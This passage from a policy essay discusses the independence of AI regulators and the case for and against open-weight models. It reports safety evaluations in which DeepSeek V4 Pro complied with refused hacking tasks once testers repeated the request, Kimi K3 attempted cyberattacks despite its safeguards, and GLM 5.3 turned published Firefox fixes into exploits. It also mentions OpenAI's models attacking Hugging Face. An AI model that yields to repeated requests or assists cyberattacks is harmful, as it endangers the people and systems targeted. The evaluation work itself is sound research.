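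Congress can still make political control harder. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. For example, a five-member AI board could have no more than three members from one party and need four votes to act. The president's party could then not punish a company without at least one vote from the other party. If the president fired both members from the other party, the remaining three could not act.

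But some presidents might be happy with a board that could not act. The four-vote rule would make it harder to use the regulator against a critic, as some people suspected the government of doing in June, but it would also make it easier to stop the regulator from regulating anyone. Congress could reduce that second risk by making the safety requirements automatic, so that no model could go on sale without approval. Firing the board would then delay new models, and the companies would want the president to replace its members.

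A body that only investigated and published its findings might have a better claim to independence, because the Court did not define the limits of executive power and accepted that some offices might not have any executive power. It also left open whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officials from being fired, and these could include the engineers who test models. The decision does not prevent states from setting up independent regulators. The dispute over federal laws that would override state AI laws is therefore more important, because such a law could remove the regulators that a president cannot fire.

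### Politicians in charge of the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is also under political control, but no national leader controls it alone, because the European Commission's 27 members must not take instructions from any government. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, but only by a two-thirds majority. Companies can appeal to the EU's courts, which can cancel or change a fine.

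The Commission also wants Europe to have a strong AI industry and negotiates with the United States over trade, both of which could affect how it treats AI companies. The old Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict. In November 2025, after companies and the Trump administration complained about European regulation, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months. Those rules are separate from the ones for general-purpose models, but the Commission oversees both.

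Under the AI Act, a panel of scientists who must be independent of AI developers can formally warn the office about a dangerous model, but the office decides what to do. The EU could also give a regulator more independence than Congress can. EU law already requires data protection authorities to be completely independent, and in 2010 the EU's highest court ruled that Germany had broken this rule by letting state governments supervise some of them. European governments could create an AI authority with similar protection, although EU case law limits how much discretion they can give a new agency.

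### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

The safeguard of independence with the best evidence is assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

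The researchers changed several things together, so the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. The changes would also be harder to copy in AI, where there may be only a few qualified evaluators and two good ones can honestly disagree about a model. But large AI companies could easily afford a levy for a similar fund. The amount should not depend on the assessors' findings, and Congress should not be able to cut the fund every year, or politicians could use the budget to pressure the regulator.

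Good evidence also supports whistleblower rewards. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. In health care, where the law often rewards people who report fraud against the government, employees revealed 41%. The study covered only discovered frauds, so it cannot show how many remained hidden. Employees of AI companies would also need a clear legal duty to judge their company against, because a dangerous experiment is not necessarily illegal.

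Having several regulators can expose one that is too lenient. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining some American banks, and Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found in 2014 that the federal supervisors lowered the banks' ratings almost twice as often as the state ones. Foreign regulators also grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did. In AI, the EU and US states could continue an investigation that the federal government had dropped. But companies may have to repeat tests or follow conflicting rules, so regulators should share test results while making their own decisions.

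Cooling-off periods, which stop officials from joining a company they have just regulated, have more indirect support. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Joseph Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that some US officials kept their salaries just below the level at which these restrictions applied. They apparently valued the chance to leave for industry, so the restrictions do affect behaviour. But a long ban could discourage good researchers from joining an AI regulator, because their knowledge would be out of date by the time they could use it elsewhere. Barring them for six months or a year from companies whose models they personally assessed seems more reasonable than barring them from the whole industry.

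Court review protects companies better than it protects the public. A judge suspended the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, for example, although another court later sided with the government. But since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), American courts have usually refused to review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. A captured regulator that ignored a dangerous model might never have to defend that decision in court. Congress could change this by setting deadlines for decisions and letting affected people sue if the regulator missed them.

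There is little direct evidence that publishing decisions makes a regulator more independent. But publication makes several other safeguards work better, because it gives judges reasons to review and gives a second regulator findings to compare with its own. It also works against pressure from both the companies and the government. For example, a president who overruled the technical staff would have to explain the decision in public.

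### Would a moratorium be easier to protect?

A body enforcing a moratorium would need many of the same experts, and it would depend on companies for information about their chips and training runs. It would probably also face more lobbying, since a halt would cost the companies more than most safety rules. In the United States, the president could dismiss its leaders under *Slaughter*, or tell them not to enforce the halt.

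A regulator that enforced a fixed compute limit would have the advantage of making fewer judgements. An official who must decide whether a model is safe enough can favour the company without anyone noticing. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and inspectors have measured a run at 10²⁵, a decision to allow the run is harder to hide, because outsiders could check it against the rule without having to understand the model.

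Companies would therefore concentrate on changing the limit and winning exemptions. This happened under the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to stop most uses of methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying pesticide, by 2005. American farmers argued that they had no good substitute for some crops, and the United States obtained exemptions for that year equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. AI companies could ask for exemptions for medical research, national security or safety work. Some requests would be reasonable, and a regulator would need the same judgement and independence to identify them as it would to approve a model.

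## Would wider access to AI weaken the large firms or the oversight of them?

Some critics of a moratorium would rather widen access to AI than ask officials to restrain a few companies. They hope this would give the large firms more competitors and let more people examine what the firms have built. The results depend on what people can access.

### Four kinds of access

The most familiar kind of wider access is cheap use of a company's model through its website or app. This helps customers, but it also makes them depend on the company, which can raise the price, change the model or cut them off. When an order forced Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026, Legion LegalTech lost the product its business relied on. The order would not have affected Legion if it had run an open-weight model on its own servers.

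Open weights are the second kind. Governments can also provide computing power and data to people who cannot afford them. Finally, a company can let outside researchers examine a closed model, whose weights it keeps private, more thoroughly than ordinary customers can.

| Kind of access | Effect on the large firms | Effect on a regulator's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap use | More customers and more user data | The company has records that a regulator could demand |
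| Open weights | Rivals can offer the same model | Anyone can test the model, but nobody can monitor all its users |
| Public computing power and data | Researchers depend on the firms somewhat less | More outsiders can afford to run tests |
| Researcher access to closed models | Little effect on their market power | Outsiders may find faults that the company missed or hid |

### The argument for openness

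The day after the 2023 pause letter appeared, Alek Tarkowski of the think tank Open Future replied with *AI is already out there. We need commons-based governance, not a moratorium* (2023). He argued that most of the harm from AI was mundane and came from systems already in use, so halting future training would not address it. He wanted people to govern AI democratically as a commons, a resource that a community shares under agreed rules. He wrote that anyone worried about safety should make sure that models and the datasets behind them are "available for scrutiny".

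Many open-weight models would not meet this standard, because a company can publish the weights without the training data. Tarkowski's argument also doesn't rule out a moratorium. A government could open existing models to scrutiny and still stop companies from training more dangerous ones.

Supporters of openness often compare AI with open-source software, which programmers around the world inspect and repair. The World Economic Forum's 2024 article *Why protecting an open AI ecosystem should be a cornerstone*, which also promotes IBM's governance software, gives the Linux Foundation as an example. The comparison is only partly right, because a programmer can find a faulty line by reading source code, but nobody can read a trillion parameters that way. Outsiders mostly have to learn about a model by testing it. An open model still has an advantage over a closed one, because they can test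 it without the developer's permission.

The argument about competition is simpler. A model needs additional software, sometimes called a harness, to become a product such as a coding assistant. Brookings points out that the owner of a closed model will build only a few harnesses, whereas anyone can build and sell one for an open model.

Open access to AI can come with enforceable rules. In *Audits, ‘soft laws’ and ‘automation bias’* (Sundar, Schmit and Villasenor, 2023), Cason Schmit of Texas A&M University described a plan called Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement. A copyleft licence lets people use and modify a work as long as they follow its terms. The AI licence would require users to follow ethical rules, such as assessing the effects of bias, and would transfer the right to sue violators to a trusted third party. Fines would help fund this enforcer, which Schmit compared to a patent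 troll (a company that makes its money by enforcing patents) working "for good".

The plan could create an enforcer without waiting for a legislature, and its rules could change faster than a law. But it would cover only developers who chose the licence. OpenAI could keep its models outside it, and a criminal who downloaded a model anonymously would ignore it. An enforcer funded by fines would have a reason to pursue wealthy violators before dangerous ones. The licence would therefore work better as an addition to a regulator than as a replacement.

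### How far behind the open models are

Estimates for 2026 put open models about four to ten months behind the leading closed models. If they were years behind, they would neither threaten the large firms nor worry a regulator much.

For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against company networks. One of them, GLM-5.2, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months. AISI warns that open models may not repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

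| Estimate | What the researchers measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI (2026), May | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| The same analysis | Private tests | 8–10 months |

Private tests are probably a better guide than public ones to how a model handles new problems, because developers can train a model on public questions or on material that resembles them. Even so, if an official restricts a closed model because of a dangerous ability, people may be able to download a model with the same ability in less than a year.

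Chinese companies make most of the best open models. Lambert and Brand (2026) found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. According to Hugging Face (2026), Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads from its site. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable. An American ban on publishing weights would not cover any of them.

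The Chinese government could restrict open-weight models but has not decided how far to go. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi called for both openness in AI and "security and controllability" (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Beijing was also reportedly considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). If it adopted them, the supply of strong open models might shrink without any treaty.

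### What a regulator loses when a company publishes the weights

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block users, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI notes that the developer permanently loses all these options once the weights are public. A developer can train an open model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI's testers did not need to undo it for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which occasionally refused a task but complied after they repeated the request a few times.

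CAISI, the American testing body, found that GLM-5.2 would help write code that exploits software flaws. The model also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison. These results show which requests a model will fulfil, and someone who gets an answer to a sensitive question is still far from having a working biological weapon.

The release of Kimi K3 shows how little a testing body can do without legal powers. The Chinese company Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). It released the weights even though the British and American institutes had reported four days earlier, according to Forkast, that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

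The same tests are also reassuring, because Kimi K3 was much worse than leading American models at exploiting flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. It scored 32%, while they averaged about 76%. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. But the institutes had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do.

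By October an open model could turn security fixes into attacks. Researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3 fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. An attacker can use such a fix to find the flaw in the old version. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model produced working attacks against six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it does not show how many criminals have used it.

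Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help protect itself when OpenAI's closed models attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic in the same article replied that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Amodei expects the imbalance to be worse in biology, where a new virus might spread long before anyone could produce and distribute a vaccine.

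Each release also increases the number of people a regulator would have to reach. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. Most are probably harmless, but no agency could examine them all.

For now, hardware limits who can run the largest open models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each one takes up half a byte, the weights fill 1,400 gigabytes, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory:

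1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5, so 18 chips

That is slightly more than the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave unmonitored. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer catch up with the frontier within about a year. Inspectors who counted chips might therefore find people running Kimi K3 but would miss those running a later, smaller model that was as capable.

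A moratorium on training would stop stronger open models from appearing if it covered the Chinese developers, but it would not remove existing copies. The public might accept it more easily because people could keep using and adapting the open models they already had.

### Who earns money from free weights

Open models put pressure on companies that sell closed ones. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic's sales to an annual rate of more than $65 billion.

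Some of the largest technology companies nevertheless want more open models. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among more than 200 companies and other organisations that signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) in July. They argued that open weights spread the gains from AI and avoid leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

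The signers may be right about competition, but many of them also have a commercial reason to support it. Someone who downloads a free model still has to run it, often on Nvidia's chips in a data centre that Amazon, Microsoft or Google owns. Those three companies control 58% of the capacity in the world's largest data centres, according to the trade publication Channel Dive. If free models lead more businesses to use AI, the owners of the chips can earn more even if the price of using a model falls. Anthropic has the opposite interest, because it rents its chips and sells access to closed models.

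Sharma thinks Chinese companies are using a similar strategy abroad, giving away model weights and selling the services around them so that customers come to depend on Chinese suppliers. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also says the leading firms' advantage increasingly comes from these services, such as hosting and safety tools.

Users of an open model also depend on its developer for the next version. Meta judged one of its models unsuitable for open release in its current form, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. If Meta keeps future models closed, national AI projects that built on its earlier ones will have to find another supplier. Unlike customers of a closed model, they can at least keep the version they have.

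Openness does not appear to have weakened the owners of computing power so far. The five largest owners increased their share of it in 2024 and 2025, while open models were becoming much more popular, though that share might have grown even faster without open models. Power over how people adapt and use AI has probably spread, since Hugging Face reports that industry's share of model development on its site fell from around 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025. The fifth premise of the case against a moratorium is therefore partly right. Open weights can reduce the power of a company that sells models, but they weaken the companies that own the chips much less, and may even help them.

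### What public computing power provides

Public computing programmes could give people an alternative to those companies. The National AI Research Resource, which the US National Science Foundation leads, has offered researchers computing power, data and models since January 2024. The foundation counts more than 800 projects (NSF). In September 2026 it awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*).

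Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). At that rate, they spend as much as the $35 million award about every 22 minutes. The comparison is a little unfair, because the award pays for coordination and support, and partners supply much of the computing power. But those partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026), so the programme gives researchers access to the large firms' resources without making the researchers independent of those firms.

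The European plan is much bigger. The EU wants up to seven "gigafactories", four with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three with at least 100,000 each. All seven together would have at least 600,000 chips. If each chip were as fast as an H100, their combined computing power would be about a third of what OpenAI was using in December 2025. The chips will probably be faster than that, but OpenAI will have expanded too.

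The budget is less certain than the headline figure of €30 billion suggests. DW reported that €10 billion would come from the EU and its member states and the rest from private investors. But Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) found a firm EU commitment of only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. The four American companies spend about that combined €2 billion in a day. Bidding has been extended and is still open, with a final deadline in February 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

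Private consortia will build and run the gigafactories, and public bodies will buy time on them. A single project could train a model on the scale of the earlier worked example if it had all 100,000 chips at one of the larger sites for 90 days, but that seems unlikely with many users sharing the site. Public computing power is more likely to help universities test models and train smaller ones. It could also let a regulator repeat a company's tests without renting chips from that company or its partners. Under a moratorium, governments would have to inspect the gigafactories too, but they would already know where the sites were.

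### Examining closed models

Open weights do little to help someone oversee OpenAI or Anthropic, because they mostly come from other developers. Researchers can study an open model such as GLM 5.3 as much as they like without learning what either company is training or using internally. To learn that, they need access to the companies' closed models.

An ordinary customer can ask a closed model questions, but the company's filters may block the most revealing ones. CAISI had deeper access when it compared Kimi K3 with American models, since it could test them with the outer safeguards off (CAISI). This helped it measure what the models could do rather than how well the filters worked. Some safety research needs the weights, including some of AISI's work on what happens inside a model. AISI can do this work with any open model, but it needs the company's consent for a closed one.

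Researchers could study a model without taking a copy of its weights, either by working on the company's premises or by running approved experiments in a secure enclave like the one in the Gemini pilot. A regulator could learn a great deal from either arrangement, but the arrangement would do almost nothing to reduce the company's market power. Without a legal right of access, the researchers would also depend on the company's goodwill, as embedded evaluators do now.

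### Between open and closed

One compromise is staged release. A company would first offer a model only through its own servers, where it could watch for misuse and correct faults, and publish the weights later. In the meantime, outside testers could examine the model, and software companies could fix the flaws it found in their products. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 had two stages in practice, but they were only 11 days apart. The institutes had time to warn people about the model, but hardly enough for anyone to act on the warning. A regulator could instead base the delay on how long defenders need.

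Another compromise is to allow open weights below a certain level of risk. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei opposes a ban on open models and calls those without dangerous abilities a public good. He wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and an exemption for weaker ones. An article in Tech Policy Press also opposes a ban but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews exclude open models.

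An open model would need a stricter test, in which testers first remove its safeguards, because some users will, and then judge what the modified model can do. The acceptable level of capability could also change over time. The ability to find certain software flaws is less dangerous after companies have repaired them, so a regulator might allow a release it had refused a year earlier.

Compute would be a poor way to decide which open models need testing. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, one of the leading open models of early 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Like DeepSeek-R1, it falls below the threshold in Anthropic's June proposal. A short set of screening tests for dangerous abilities would identify more of these models, at a modest cost to small developers.

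The larger difficulty is that a national rule cannot keep a foreign company from publishing its weights. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it is vulnerable to them too. Without such cooperation, governments can still try to limit the chips available for training. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can work only if they target the right chokepoints. Hedlin proposes that the United States develop safer open models as an alternative to the Chinese ones. These might attract businesses and universities, but someone planning an attack could still choose the model with the weakest safeguards.
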